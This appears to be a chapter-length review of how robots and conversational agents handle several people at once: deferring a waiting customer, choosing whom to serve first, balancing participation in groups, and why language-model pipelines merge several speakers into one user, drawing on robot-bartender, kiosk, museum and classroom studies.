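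In a second experiment, 25 people watched video clips and pressed a button as soon as they thought a customer wanted service. They caught 97% of the real orders, but also responded to between 14% and 21% of the clips in which nobody was ordering. Loth and colleagues infer that ignoring a customer is worse than offering service by mistake, and they advise a robot to ask when it is unsure. That advice suits a bartender with nothing else to do, but when the robot at the booth is talking to Aiko, a mistaken "How can I help you?" interrupts her as well as bothering a stranger. A glance is a less disruptive way to check, because someone who wants service will probably look back.

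*Comparing Task-Based and Socially Intelligent Behaviour in a Robot Bartender* (Giuliani, Petrick and colleagues, 2013) lists other habits that researchers have observed in real bartenders. Bartenders serve people in the order they arrive, and take all of a group's orders before serving any of its drinks. If someone new arrives during an order, the bartender nods to them, finishes the order and then serves them. The nod works because it doesn't call for a reply, whereas "How can I help you?" would oblige the newcomer to answer and leave the bartender with two orders in progress.

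*Social Behavior Recognition Using Body Posture and Head Pose for Human-Robot Interaction* (Gaschler, Jentzsch and colleagues) analysed 108 orders and found that customers used body and head position to end an exchange as well as to start it. A robot could use the same signals to tell when Aiko is leaving and Yukio's turn has come.

### Deciding whom to engage

Engagement is the process by which a person and an agent start, keep up and end an interaction. A telephone system can treat a call as engagement, but a robot in a public place has to work out who is engaged with it. *Models for Multiparty Engagement in Open-World Dialog* (Bohus and Horvitz, 2009) gives the most detailed model of how an agent can manage engagement. The agent senses what each person is doing, decides whom to engage, and then shows its decision.

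For sensing, the system keeps three estimates about each person:

- **State:** whether the person is engaged in a given interaction.
- **Action:** what the person is doing about it. Someone outside the interaction is either trying to engage or doing nothing, and someone inside is either maintaining it or disengaging.
- **Intention:** whether the person would respond positively if the system engaged them.

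A person becomes engaged only if they and the system both act to engage. They stay engaged as long as both maintain the interaction, and either side can end it alone.

The model can represent a queue because it separates intention from action. Yukio wants to talk to the robot but isn't trying to start yet, because he can see that it is busy with Aiko. The system estimates his intention from his current state and action, its own last action, its previous estimate, and evidence such as his path through the room and his glances. *On the Challenges and Opportunities of Physically Situated Dialog* (Bohus and Horvitz, 2010) describes a kiosk that learned to make such estimates without anyone labelling the data. At first, people pressed a button to begin, and the kiosk learned what they tended to do before pressing it. It could then predict with few errors who would engage, up to three seconds in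 advance. The patterns it learned depended on which way it faced, so a robot would have to learn again at each new site.

The system decides whom to engage by combining these estimates with what it knows about people's goals, who is with whom, and what has happened so far. It can have only one active interaction at a time, but can suspend others and resume them later. Bohus and Horvitz wrote the rules for this step by hand, because the right choice depends on the job.

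In the last step, the system acts on its decision. To engage someone, the avatar looks at them and, if they are looking elsewhere, says something like "Excuse me!" It may then greet them, and it watches for a response. If they don't respond within a set time, the attempt has failed and the system decides again.

Bohus and Horvitz tried the model for 20 days on a quiz kiosk near an office kitchenette. In 17 of the 121 encounters, the system detected somebody watching another person play. It interrupted the game 23 times to ask a watcher to join in, and the watcher answered 20 times. Six other times, it deferred a watcher by telling them that the game was nearly over and they could play next. Six deferrals are too few to show how well people wait after hearing one.

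### A wait, second by second

At the booth, a deferral might go like this. Times are in seconds from Yukio's arrival at the counter.

| Time | What happens | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | Yukio walks towards the booth while the robot tells Aiko the way to Muji | Predicts that he wants service and keeps talking to Aiko |
| 0 | Yukio stops at the counter and looks at the robot | Records his arrival |
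| 2 | The robot reaches the end of a sentence, with more of the route to come | Glances at Yukio and nods, with its body still facing Aiko |
| 2.8 | Yukio stays where he is | Looks back at Aiko and continues |
| 12 | The robot finishes, and Aiko types the floor number into her phone | Tells Yukio, "I'll be with you next" |
| 15 | Aiko asks whether the shop sells furniture | Turns back to her and answers |
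| 40 | Aiko thanks the robot and walks away | Says goodbye to her |
| 42 | Yukio is now the only person waiting | Says, "Thanks for waiting. How can I help you?" |

The robot glances at Yukio in the middle of giving directions because looking at him as it finished talking might prompt him to speak. It gives the spoken notice when Aiko is busy with her phone and nobody is waiting for it to speak. In Bohus and Horvitz's model, Aiko's interaction continues during the nod. For the spoken notice, the robot suspends that interaction, opens a brief one with Yukio, closes it and resumes Aiko's.

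Deferring Yukio therefore requires the robot to notice him, show him his place in line, keep its conversation with Aiko intact, and return to him as promised.

Much of the evidence on these comes from JAMES, a European project that built a robot bartender with two industrial arms and a talking head. Foster, Gaschler and colleagues (2012), in *Two People Walk Into a Bar*, describe how it handles customer B, who arrives while customer A is ordering. A planning program produces one list of actions covering both people:

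1. Tell B to wait ("One moment, please").
2. Greet A, take A's order, serve the drink and say goodbye.
3. Thank B for waiting.
4. Take B's order, serve the drink and say goodbye.

The robot's original plan includes returning to B, so B doesn't need to ask again. If something unexpected happens, such as a customer giving an answer the robot can't understand, the program makes a new plan from the current situation.

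### Noticing who is waiting

Foster and colleagues tested the robot bartender with 31 people. Each ordered a drink alone, then with an experimenter standing nearby who didn't want one, and finally with an experimenter who did. In the last scenario, the robot served both customers in fewer than half of the 31 trials. It never detected the second customer in 13 of them. In the 16 trials where it recognised that the second customer wanted service, it served the drink 15 times (94%).

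Participants rated the two-customer scenario 4.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.7 and 6.6 for the other two. They always did this scenario last, so boredom or impatience may also have lowered the ratings. But ratings tended to be higher when the second customer got a drink, which suggests that failing to serve that customer mattered.

A robot may make some people wait longer because it has more trouble detecting them, even if no one programmed it to serve them later. In the later test by Giuliani and colleagues, the robot took an average of 58.5 seconds to serve the first drink to women and 48.4 seconds to men. The researchers suspect the cause was the vision system, which its developers had trained mainly on men. Only 12 of the 40 participants were women, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

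A robot may also respond to people who don't want anything. In *Directions Robot*, Bohus, Saw and Horvitz (2014) put a small humanoid robot opposite the lifts in a Microsoft building, where it offered directions to offices and meeting rooms. It used a hand-written rule to decide when to start a conversation, based on how close people were and whether they faced it. Of the 249 conversations it started in a week, 18% were mistakes, mostly with people walking past. These mistakes seemed to do little harm, because the robot only said "Hi!" They would matter more if the robot stopped serving somebody to greet a person who didn't want help.

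Standing near a robot and looking at it is also weaker evidence that someone wants service than the same behaviour in a bar, because people are curious about robots. In the second week, visitors asked the Directions Robot for directions in 138 conversations, and the researchers judged that only 23% of these came from a real need. They counted doubtful cases as people testing the robot, so the true share may be higher. At the booth, someone who walks up and stares may just be curious, and the robot can ask whether they need help once Aiko has gone.

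### Letting people know they are next

The JAMES robot bartender often reacted to a new customer within a hundredth of a second, but some people who arrived while it was serving waited up to 18 seconds for it to acknowledge them. Its arm took 22 seconds to hand over a drink, and the robot did not greet anyone until it had finished. A human bartender can nod while pouring. Designers should let a robot's head and voice respond to newcomers while the rest of it keeps working.

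Some evidence suggests that people value being acknowledged. Robovie's bystanders, who got a greeting and a few glances, liked it more than the people it ignored did. *Multi-party Interaction with a Robot Receptionist* (Moujahid, Hastie and Lemon, 2022) compared four ways for a receptionist to behave when somebody new arrives. The robot was a Furhat (Moujahid, Wilson and colleagues, *Demonstration of a Robot Receptionist with Multi-party Situated Interaction*), whose solid head could show a group where it was looking. People thought the robot more intelligent and more conscious when it reacted to the newcomer with its eyes or head. To seem polite, it had to combine these signals with speech.

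Moujahid and colleagues collected these opinions in an online survey, and the behaviour may feel different to someone who is standing in line and wants to leave. The answers still support using both signals at the booth, with a nod straight away and a few words at the next pause.

*Training and evaluation of an MDP model for social multi-user human-robot interaction* (2013) compared asking people to wait with ignoring them, but only in a simulation. Keizer, Foster and colleagues gave each simulated customer a patience level that fell over time, and the customer left when it reached zero. If the robot politely asked a customer to wait, their patience rose by a fixed amount. Whether asking or ignoring worked better depended on the patience settings the researchers chose. The simulation can't show whether asking makes real people more patient, because the researchers assumed that it does.

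Keizer and colleagues also tested the bartender with 37 people, but they compared a hand-written policy that asked people to wait with one the robot had learned in the simulation. People who used the learned policy were more likely to think they had ordered successfully. That result doesn't isolate the effect of asking someone to wait, because the two policies also differed in how readily they asked for an order.

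### Keeping the first conversation going

Acknowledging a newcomer doesn't have to delay the person already being served. Giuliani and colleagues had 20 people order from a robot bartender that only took orders and handed out drinks, and another 20 from one that also nodded to newcomers, treated groups together and served in order of arrival. Each participant came to the bar with one experimenter, and a second experimenter arrived later. The more sociable robot took more turns (15.5 on average, compared with 11.0), but total time did not differ significantly. It also served the first drink sooner, after 46.3 seconds instead of 55.6, probably because it finished with the first group before starting on the latecomer.

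The two versions got similar ratings overall, but this doesn't show that deferral makes no difference to people. All the ratings came from people in Aiko's position. The latecomer who had to wait, in Yukio's position, was always an experimenter and gave no rating.

A bigger danger for Aiko is that the robot will wrongly detect that she has left. In its second week, the Directions Robot used a model trained on video to recognise when someone was standing in a conversational position in front of it. The model misclassified only 4.9% of video frames in testing. With it, the robot started fewer conversations by mistake but ended many more too early.

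| | Hand-written rule | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations begun by mistake | 18% | 6% |
| Proper conversations ended too early | 8% | 22% |

The trained version ended 14% of conversations too early when one person was present and 28% when there were two or more. When people turned to talk to a companion or moved suddenly as they laughed, the robot mistook this for leaving. It would interrupt itself and tell them, "Well, catch you later then."

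A model with few errors per frame can still behave this badly, because the robot checked every frame and a single confident mistake was enough to end the conversation. If the chance of such a mistake is 0.5% each second, the chance of at least one in a one-minute conversation is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or about 26%. This is a rough illustration, since real mistakes cluster together. A robot therefore needs more evidence to end a conversation than to continue it, because if it continues wrongly, it can check again a moment later.

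Bohus and colleagues suggest treating a turn of the head as a possible pause. The robot would stop talking for a moment and say goodbye only if the person left. Pausing is especially important when somebody else is waiting. Aiko will probably look round when Yukio walks up, and a robot that mistakes her glance for a departure will stop serving her and serve him instead.

The robot also has to keep listening to Aiko while it talks to Yukio. In 14 of the 23 cases where the quiz kiosk invited a watcher to join in, the current player spoke up. Some answered for the watcher, and others urged the watcher to say yes. Bohus and Horvitz concluded that the system should let the current user take part in these side conversations. When the robot tells Yukio that he is next, Aiko may say, "Let him go first, I'm still deciding," which would solve the problem if the robot treats it as an answer rather than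 an interruption.

### Coming back as promised

To return to the right person, the robot has to remember who was waiting and in what order. The JAMES bartender does this by memorising who came first, according to *Doing research in the pub* (2013), an announcement from Bielefeld University. This depends on reliable tracking. In three of the 20 trials with the more sociable bartender, the vision system lost a customer and the robot treated them as a new arrival, in some cases several times. The extra nods this caused were harmless, but a customer treated as new also loses their place in the order.

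The quiz kiosk had similar trouble. Vision problems, such as losing a face or mixing up two people, affected seven of its 17 encounters with several people, and four of those encounters broke down. If the robot at the booth confuses Yukio with someone who arrived after him, it will thank the wrong person for waiting. When it isn't sure, it can ask "Who's next?", as shop assistants do, because people in a short queue usually know.

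The robot should also be careful about what it promises. It controls the order of service, so it can safely tell Yukio "You're next", but whether it can keep a promise like "I'll be with you in a minute" depends on how many more questions Aiko has. A time is more useful to Yukio, who could look at a shop window if he knew he had five minutes, but a badly wrong estimate is worse than none. None of the robot trials varied what the robot promised or measured how people reacted when it failed to return, so this part of deferral has the least evidence.

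### Whom to serve first

So far, Aiko has been first because she arrived first. Real bartenders follow this rule, and it requires knowing only the order in which people arrived. But it can be very inefficient. Suppose Aiko reaches the booth just before Yukio, and she needs 180 seconds of help while he needs 10.

| | Aiko waits | Yukio waits | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiko first | 0 seconds | 180 seconds | 90 seconds |
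| Yukio first | 10 seconds | 0 seconds | 5 seconds |

The robot finishes both requests after 190 seconds in either order. Serving Yukio first makes Aiko wait 10 seconds longer and Yukio three minutes less. When two people are waiting, serving the shorter request first gives the lower average wait.

An average treats every second of waiting as equally bad, which is wrong if one person is in more of a hurry. Let *w* be the cost of each second that a person waits, and *t* the time their request takes. If Aiko goes first, Yukio's wait costs *w*(Yukio) × *t*(Aiko). If Yukio goes first, her wait costs *w*(Aiko) × *t*(Yukio). Comparing the two shows that the robot should first serve whoever has the higher value of

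*w* / *t*

This rule accounts for both how urgent a request is and how long it takes. Aiko's request takes 18 times as long as Yukio's, so she should go first only if each second of waiting is more than 18 times as bad for her as for Yukio. If a father who can't find his child arrives and needs 60 seconds of help, six times as long as Yukio needs, he should go ahead of Yukio because waiting is plainly more than six times as bad for him.

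Putting short requests first has practical problems. The robot usually can't know how long Yukio's request will take until he has explained it, and by then it has begun to serve him. Some questions that seem quick also turn out to be long. If one in four takes 180 seconds instead of 10, letting Yukio go first makes Aiko wait 52.5 seconds on average, and three minutes a quarter of the time. A steady stream of short requests could also keep her waiting indefinitely, so the robot needs a limit, such as letting at most one person go ahead of anyone who is waiting.

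A robot may also learn to favour short requests without anyone intending it. In Keizer and colleagues' simulation, the robot lost two points for every video frame in which a customer was waiting, and it was trained to maximise its total score. In a bar, where each drink takes about the same time to serve, this scoring gives the robot no reason to prefer one customer to another. At an information booth, it would reward the robot for serving Yukio first. If the designers want the robot to respect arrival order, they have to give it a record of who came first and a penalty for serving people out of turn.

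### Serving someone out of turn

Aiko may object to losing her place even if she waits only 10 seconds longer. The average wait falls because Yukio is served sooner, but Aiko gets nothing in return for her delay. She also can't check the robot's reasons, because everyone at the counter can see who arrived first but only the robot has an estimate of how long each request will take. A customer who learns that short requests go first has a reason to describe every request as a quick question. If the robot has already told Aiko that she is next, serving Yukio first also breaks a promise.

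In 2010, Bohus and Horvitz described choosing among several people who want one service point as an unsolved problem, and argued that a solution would have to weigh fairness, etiquette and the drawbacks of interrupting. The bartender trials offer only limited evidence of how much people mind being served out of turn. The version that just took orders and served drinks could serve a latecomer before the participant who had ordered first, yet its average ratings were no worse than those of the more sociable version. Among participants who used the system in German, however, those with the simpler version tended to find it less lifelike. People in a laboratory study may also be more tolerant than shoppers in a hurry.

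Arrival order is therefore the best default. When changing the order would save a lot of time, the robot can ask the person who would lose their place: "Would you mind if I gave him a programme first? It will only take ten seconds." Aiko then knows the reason for the delay and how long it will last, and she can refuse. If asking takes four seconds and she agrees, Yukio waits four seconds and Aiko 14, an average of nine, which is still far below 90. If changing the order would save only a few seconds, asking isn't worth the time it takes.

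Sometimes the robot can help Yukio without delaying Aiko. While she reads a map or phones a friend about what to buy, it can hand him a programme. It should tell her, "I'm still here when you're ready," so that she doesn't think it has finished with her. None of this settles what to do when Katsu and Mari want different restaurants for the same dinner, because serving one of them first would decide for both.

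In an emergency, the robot should switch people without asking permission. If the father of the missing child comes to the counter, it can say to Aiko, "I have to help him right away. You're next," and turn to him. Afterwards it should go back to her before helping anyone else, thank her for waiting, and pick up the directions where it stopped.

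## Dividing attention within a group

Aiko and Yukio had separate requests, so the robot could finish with one before starting on the other. People who share a task need its attention at the same time, and one of them can get far more of it than the rest. Suppose Katsu and Mari return to the booth with Katsu's grandmother, Hana, to choose a restaurant together. Katsu does 60% of the talking, Mari 30% and Hana 10%. If the robot looks at whoever is speaking and responds to what they say, it will divide its attention in roughly the same proportions, and the family may well end up at the restaurant Katsu wants.

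### Measuring unequal participation

A simple measure of how unequally people talk is the sum of the differences between every pair of people's shares of the talk, divided by the number of people minus one. It is 0 when everybody talks equally and 1 when one person does all the talking. Asano, Litman and colleagues, in *What metrics of participation balance predict outcomes of collaborative learning*, call this measure inequality of participation. It is a version of the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

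In Hana's family, Katsu and Mari differ by 0.3, Mari and Hana by 0.2, and Katsu and Hana by 0.5:

(0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5) / (3 − 1) = 0.5

With three people, the result always equals the largest share minus the smallest. The middle share makes no difference, so groups with quite different problems can get the same score. Asano and colleagues also tested a measure based on entropy, a quantity from information theory:

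1 + Σ *p* logₙ(*p*)

Here *p* is a person's share, *n* is the number of people, and the sum covers everyone in the group. Someone who says nothing adds zero to the sum. This measure also runs from 0 to 1, but it is more sensitive to a person who hardly speaks.

| Shares of the talk | Inequality of participation | Entropy measure |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 67%, 17%, 17% (one person dominates) | 0.50 | 0.21 |
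| 50%, 50%, 0% (one person is silent) | 0.50 | 0.37 |

A designer who mainly wants to avoid leaving anyone out should use the entropy measure or track the smallest share. Either measure also works for the agent's own attention. Under the quizmaster's gaze rules, the robot looked at Katsu for 5.1 seconds of a six-second question and at Mari for 0.9, which gives an inequality of 0.7.

An agent can measure each person's share in turns, words or seconds of speech. The choice matters because "okay" and a full explanation each count as one turn. Asano and colleagues ran two studies in which pairs of students taught maths problems to a robot called Emma. When one student said many more words than the other while the two talked to each other, the pair tended to learn less. In the second study, the correlation between this inequality and test scores was −0.89 after controlling for scores on an earlier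 test. Inequality in the number of turns did not predict learning in the first study, and neither did inequality in how much the students talked with Emma. Giving everyone equal time with the agent may therefore do little for a group whose members still don't talk to each other.

Each study had only 13 pairs, and many students already knew most of the answers. The correlation also doesn't show that more equal talk causes learning, because students who understand a problem may find it easier to discuss.

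### Looking at the quieter person

*Robot Gaze Can Mediate Participation Imbalance in Groups with Different Skill Levels* (Gillet, Cumbal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a robot could even out participation in a conversation using only its gaze. The 72 participants played a word game in Swedish in pairs, each with one native speaker and one learner. The players gave clues, and a Furhat robot tried to guess the word.

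*Not just another quiet student* (Asadi and Fischer, 2025) describes a robot that adapted its gaze to how much each of two players had spoken. While the more active player was talking, the robot looked at both players equally, so the quieter one got half its gaze without saying anything. While the quieter player was talking, the robot divided its gaze according to how much each had spoken so far. Participation was more even with this adaptive gaze than with gaze that did not adapt.

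The players' personal traits still had the most influence on how much they spoke overall. The university, KTH, was more optimistic in *Robots can use eye contact to draw out reluctant participants in group* (2021), claiming that the robot could involve "even the most reluctant participants". The published result supports a smaller claim, that gaze can shift the balance between two people.

A device doesn't need a face to have this effect. In *Micbot*, Tennent, Shen and Jung (2019) put a robotic microphone on a table between three people who were solving problems together. It turned towards whoever was speaking, and every three minutes it turned to the quietest person for 15 seconds, which adds up to only about 45 seconds in a ten-minute discussion. Other groups had a microphone that moved at random or stayed still. Asadi and Fischer report that the responsive microphone made conversation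 more balanced, and Asano and colleagues add that it improved the teams' results.

Asadi and Fischer adapted Micbot's behaviour for a small humanoid robot, but it got the quietest person to speak in only one of 43 attempts. Groups of three students discussed a question, with two in the room and the third taking part through a telepresence robot, a screen on wheels that the student drove from elsewhere. The humanoid turned its head to the quietest person for 15 seconds if one person spoke for more than 30 seconds or if somebody had been silent for more than 90 seconds.

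In 29 of the failures, the person was facing away from the robot. Micbot sat in the middle of a table, whereas these students could walk around and often stood at a whiteboard with their backs to the robot. Students sometimes stood so close together that it would have been hard to tell which of them the robot was looking at. In 11 other failures, the person noticed the robot looking and stayed silent.

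### Asking the quieter person a question

For the next two questions, Asadi and Fischer's robot spoke instead. It asked "Do you agree?", "What do you think?" or "What's your opinion?" when someone had been silent for about 90 seconds or had missed six turns, or when nobody had spoken for five seconds. Somebody answered 30 of its 34 questions, but the intended person spoke in only 57% of those cases. Seventeen answers lasted at least three seconds, and the other 13 were shorter, such as "Yes, I agree."

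Speech clearly worked better than gaze, even though the robot always tried gaze first and speech later, when the students had got used to the task. The effect on balance is less certain. On the last question, the most talkative student in the room took a smaller share than in groups without a robot, and the quieter one took a larger share. Asadi and Fischer also report a significant change for the remote student, but their figures don't support it. Their *t* of −0.42 would correspond to a significance level of about 0.68, not the 0.001 they give. A person controlled the robot throughout, so the results don't show whether software could have chosen the right moments.

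In an earlier experiment, published in 2017, Gabriel Skantze had a Furhat robot play a collaborative game with pairs of people. The robot sometimes asked one player a question, using its gaze and head to show which, and sometimes let either player answer. According to Asadi and Fischer, choosing whom to address this way made participation more equal, which benefited the less active player. Asano and colleagues note that Skantze also found participation was less balanced when the players differed in age and gender. A robot helping Katsu and his grandmother will therefore probably start with an uneven conversation.

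The largest test of directed questions took place at a middle school in Genoa. Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2024), in *Moderating Group Conversation Dynamics with Social Robots*, had 300 pupils talk with a humanoid robot called Pepper in groups of four, for 15 minutes per group. The robot kept a record of the most recent turns and calculated a score for each pupil:

*D* = 0.5 × share of speaking time + 0.5 × share of words

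The robot then addressed the pupil with the lowest score. In the "hard" version, if somebody else answered, the robot ignored them and repeated the question. In the "soft" version, it replied to whoever had answered and then asked the intended pupil again. In another pair of versions, the robot ignored the scores and looked for subgroups of pupils who tended to speak one after another, then addressed someone from a different subgroup each time.

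| How the robot chose whom to address | Average gap in speaking time between the most and least talkative pupils |
|---|---|
| No attempt to steer the conversation | 40 seconds |
| Quietest pupil, hard version | 8 seconds |
| Quietest pupil, soft version | 7 seconds |
| Pupil from another subgroup, hard version | 19 seconds |
| Pupil from another subgroup, soft version | 20 seconds |

Ignoring the pupils who answered out of turn brought no benefit, and people whom Robovie ignored liked it less than the others did. If Katsu answers a question meant for Hana, the robot can acknowledge his answer and still turn to her.

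The large fall from 40 seconds to 7 is partly a result of the method, because a robot that always questions the quietest pupil will narrow the gap as long as pupils answer when asked. The experiment doesn't show whether the quiet pupils wanted to talk more or whether the conversations were any better.

### Giving listening signals

An agent can also encourage someone who is already talking by nodding or saying "mm". Linguists call these backchannels, because a listener gives them without taking the turn. In 2022, Ronald Cumbal and colleagues adapted the Swedish word game to test backchannels instead of gaze alone. Engwall, Cumbal and Majlesi (2023), in *Socio-cultural perception of robot backchannels*, built on that work with 38 adults, most of them in pairs of a native speaker and a learner.

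For nine pairs, the robot treated both players alike and responded at about 35% of the suitable moments. For the other ten, it gave more signals to whoever had spoken less, and made them more energetic by adding a smile or a nod. The less active players received 2.1 times as many signals per minute of speech as they would have under equal treatment, and the more active players received 0.85 times as many. Engwall and colleagues found that this could substantially reduce the difference in speaking time, though responses varied with factors such as age, gender and first language.

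The adaptive robot also gave more signals overall, 5.3 per minute of speech compared with 3.7, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of favouring the quieter player from that of a more responsive and expressive robot.

Listening signals only work after a person has said something, so the robot can't use them while Hana is silent. Once she starts talking, a nod may keep her going without pressuring her, and it doesn't interrupt her as a question would.

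### A field study in a museum

Most of these experiments gave people a task in a room with a robot, but visitors to a public place can walk away, arrive halfway through or ignore the agent. In *Are We Generalizing from the Exception?*, Müller, Jeschke and Richert (2025) had visitors to the Deutsches Museum in Bonn try a conversation designed for groups. Of the 188 people in their analysis, 113 talked with a Furhat robot and 75 with an animated character on a screen.

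The design changed only the agent's wording. German has different words for "you" for one person and for several, so an agent that asks a family "Wie kann ich dir helfen?" is offering to help just one of them. When its camera detected a group, the agent used the plural "euch". On some days the researchers switched this off, and the agent spoke to groups as if to one person.

The plural wording did not significantly affect people's satisfaction with the conversation for either agent. Müller and colleagues suggest that visitors may not have noticed it. Many of the agent's sentences, such as an answer about the weather, don't contain "you", and some conversations began with one person before others joined.

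The study could also have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that with 188 people they had a 63% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, and that they would have needed 270 for the usual 80%. The actual chance was lower than 63%, because they analysed the two agents separately, with at most 113 people in each test.

The laboratory benefits did not reappear in the museum, but the agents there did not try to draw out quiet visitors with gaze or questions, and the researchers measured satisfaction rather than who spoke. The pupils in Genoa were outside a laboratory, but they were in an organised session. Whether an agent can balance participation among people who have just walked up to it is still an open question. Asadi and Fischer's results suggest that gaze will often fail in such encounters, since visitors to a museum or a shopping mall also turn away to look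 at other things.

### How an agent favours people by accident

A robot can favor Katsu without being programmed to. If it turns to each speaker and nods at a fixed rate, he will get 60% of its gaze and nods because he does 60% of the talking. In the school groups without steering, Grassi and colleagues saw that one pupil often came to dominate, and the gap between the most and least talkative pupils grew as the conversation went on.

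Loudness and distance add to this. The school robot began recording only when the sound exceeded a set level. In an open space, doubling a speaker's distance from the microphone cuts the amplitude of the voice reaching it by about half. If Hana stands behind the other two and speaks softly, some of her remarks may not trigger the recorder. Other settings can also disadvantage hesitant speakers. The robot in the Swedish word game gave listening signals only during utterances longer than a second and a half, so a learner who spoke in short bursts would have received few of them.

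Speech recognisers also make more mistakes with some voices than with others. A strong accent, very young or old age, or a condition that affects speech can make a person harder to understand. When the robot fails to understand Hana, it can't act on what she wants, and she may stop trying to talk to it.

Recognition errors can also mislead a system meant to correct imbalance. Suppose Katsu, Mari and Hana talk for equal lengths of time and say 100 words each, but the recogniser catches 90 of Katsu's words, 90 of Mari's and only 45 of Hana's. Their measured shares of the words are 40%, 40% and 20%. The school robot's score would be 0.37 for Katsu and Mari and 0.27 for Hana, so the robot would treat her as the quiet one and keep asking her questions, even though it kept failing to understand her answers.

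The robot can detect this problem by comparing the two halves of the score, speaking time and word count. Hana has a third of the speaking time but only a fifth of the words. Some people speak slowly, but a large difference is a reason to check the recogniser before urging her to say more. The robot could show what it heard on a screen and let her correct it. Designers should also measure error rates separately for the accents, ages and speech impairments they expect among users, because a good average can hide very poor results for a few people.

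Errors in the robot's own speech can have a similar effect. Asadi and Fischer's robot never used names, because its voice sometimes mispronounced local or uncommon ones. If a robot used only the names it could pronounce, people with uncommon names would lose the clearest signal that a question was for them.

### Whether shares should be equal

Equal shares are easy to check and don't require the agent to judge whose contribution matters most, but they are a poor goal when people have different needs, knowledge or wishes. Hana may talk for only 10% of the time, but if she can't eat shellfish, the robot needs to learn that. In the Swedish game, the learner had more to gain from speaking than the native speaker did, which would justify giving the learner more than half the time.

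An agent can set a target share of the conversation for each person and address whoever is furthest below their target. Suppose Katsu has had 60% of the conversation, Mari 30% and Hana 10%. With equal targets of 33%, Hana is 23 percentage points short and Mari 3, so the robot asks Hana. If Hana has told the robot that she will eat anything and would rather listen, the targets might be 45% for Katsu, 45% for Mari and 10% for Hana. Mari is then 15 points short and Hana is on target, so the robot asks Mari. *Strategies for Controlling the Conversation Dynamics in Multi-Party Human-Robot Interaction* (Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2025) describes ways of choosing whom to address that can make participation either more or less balanced.

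Expertise is harder to allow for, because people often hesitate to contradict those who know most. *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy* (Komura, Ozaki and Yamada, 2024) describes a study of ten groups at a Japanese university hospital, each with an experienced doctor and two students or junior doctors. Each group held three ten-minute discussions about AI in medicine. In one, a small robot ignored the senior doctor, turned towards the juniors when they spoke, and every minute asked the quieter junior "What do you think?" In another, it treated all three people alike, and in the third it did nothing.

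The title overstates the results. The senior doctors' speaking time varied across the three conditions and tended to be lowest when the robot ignored them, but no two conditions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The juniors' speaking time did not differ significantly either. Ignoring the senior doctor is also a questionable way to create balance, since that doctor may know something the patient's care depends on. The robot could invite the juniors to speak and still listen to everyone.

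### When a quiet person would rather not speak

Some people are quiet because they can't get a word in, and others because they are content to listen. How much each person talks doesn't show which is the case, and a robot that asks a quiet person a question in front of everyone may embarrass them if they have nothing to add.

Komura and colleagues found some support for this concern. In the discussions where the robot did nothing, the juniors were less satisfied when speaking time was more equal (the correlation between inequality and their satisfaction was 0.67). The researchers found no significant correlation when the robot was active, and they suggest that its prompts made speaking less stressful. One participant wrote that the robot had helped to break the silence. With only ten groups, either result could be due to chance.

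Asadi and Fischer's results are also ambiguous. In the 11 cases where a student noticed the robot's gaze and said nothing, the student may have been declining an invitation, or may not have realised it was one. The 13 short answers could have come from people who agreed and had no more to say, or from people who wanted the robot to leave them alone. Participants rated the robot above 5 out of 7 on average for qualities such as friendliness and fairness, but the researchers did not report separate ratings from the quiet students it had prompted.

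People who say little may still be taking part. Oertel, Jonell and colleagues (2021) report in *Towards an Engagement-Aware Attentive Artificial Listener for Multi-Party Interactions* that in human groups, attentive listeners nodded and made brief responses most often, side participants less often, and people on the edge of the conversation least. A listener was also 4.6 times as likely to say something like "mhm" while they and the speaker were looking at each other. If a quiet person nods when the robot looks at them, they are probably following and are less likely to be left out, though the nod doesn't show whether they want to speak.

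Hana can miss or ignore a look without anyone noticing, but if the robot asks her a question, everyone hears it and waits for her answer. The robot should therefore begin by looking at her while asking the whole family what kind of food they like. If she doesn't respond and her answer would affect the choice, it can ask her directly, preferably with an easy question such as "Is there anything you can't eat?" If she says anything is fine, the robot should accept that and stop asking, even if her share of the conversation stays at 10%.

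## Why language models treat several people as one user

Suppose Katsu, Mari and Hana have chosen a restaurant and a robot can book their table. Katsu asks Mari, "Shall we go at six?" Mari answers, "No, seven," and Hana tells the robot, "Book it." The language model behind the robot may receive all this as one message from one person, who seems to have suggested six, changed to seven and asked for a booking. The robot then books the table for seven o'clock, although Katsu hasn't agreed to that time.

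The mistake comes from the system's single-user design, which assumes that all input comes from one person, is meant for the system and calls for a reply. It happens even though every word of the transcript is correct.

### How three remarks become one message

Many voice assistants are pipelines of separate programs. One turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. The single-user assumption enters at every step:

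| Step | What the step takes for granted | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A detector waits for silence to mark the end of a turn | One person did all the talking before the silence | Three quick remarks become one stretch of speech |
| A recogniser transcribes the speech | The words matter, and the voices do not | "Shall we go at six? No, seven. Book it." |
| The software passes the text to the model as the user's message | There is one user, who is talking to the system | One person appears to have changed their mind |
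| The model writes a reply | Every message calls for one | The model agrees to book for seven |
| A synthesiser speaks the reply | Everyone is waiting to hear it | The robot talks over Katsu as he starts to object |

The third step is the hardest to avoid. Chat models receive text in sections labelled by role, typically one for the developer's instructions, one for the user and one for the model's replies. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a range of leading models through interfaces that had no separate roles for different end users, so the researchers had to put everyone's words into the one user role and write the speakers' names into the text.

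The fourth step reflects how developers train the models. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) points out that training teaches a model to give the best possible response to a prompt, on the assumption that some response is needed.

If the system remembers past conversations, the same assumption can affect later ones. *GroupMemBench* (2026) reports that almost all memory systems for AI agents, and almost all tests of those systems, assume a single user. A robot that stores "the user prefers seven" may offer Katsu a table at seven next week.

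### Four kinds of failure

The robot may answer talk meant for somebody else, as one of the models tested on LOOKAWAY usually did. Ma and colleagues measured the same failure in eight speech models. In conversations where somebody asked the assistant for help by name, a model called PersonaPlex stayed silent in only 4% of the 20,360 stretches where it should have. The best model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, stayed silent in 93%. It spoke after 95.5% of the requests for the assistant but only 4.0% of those for another person or device, so it was telling the two kinds of request apart. However, only 45% of its answers were correct.

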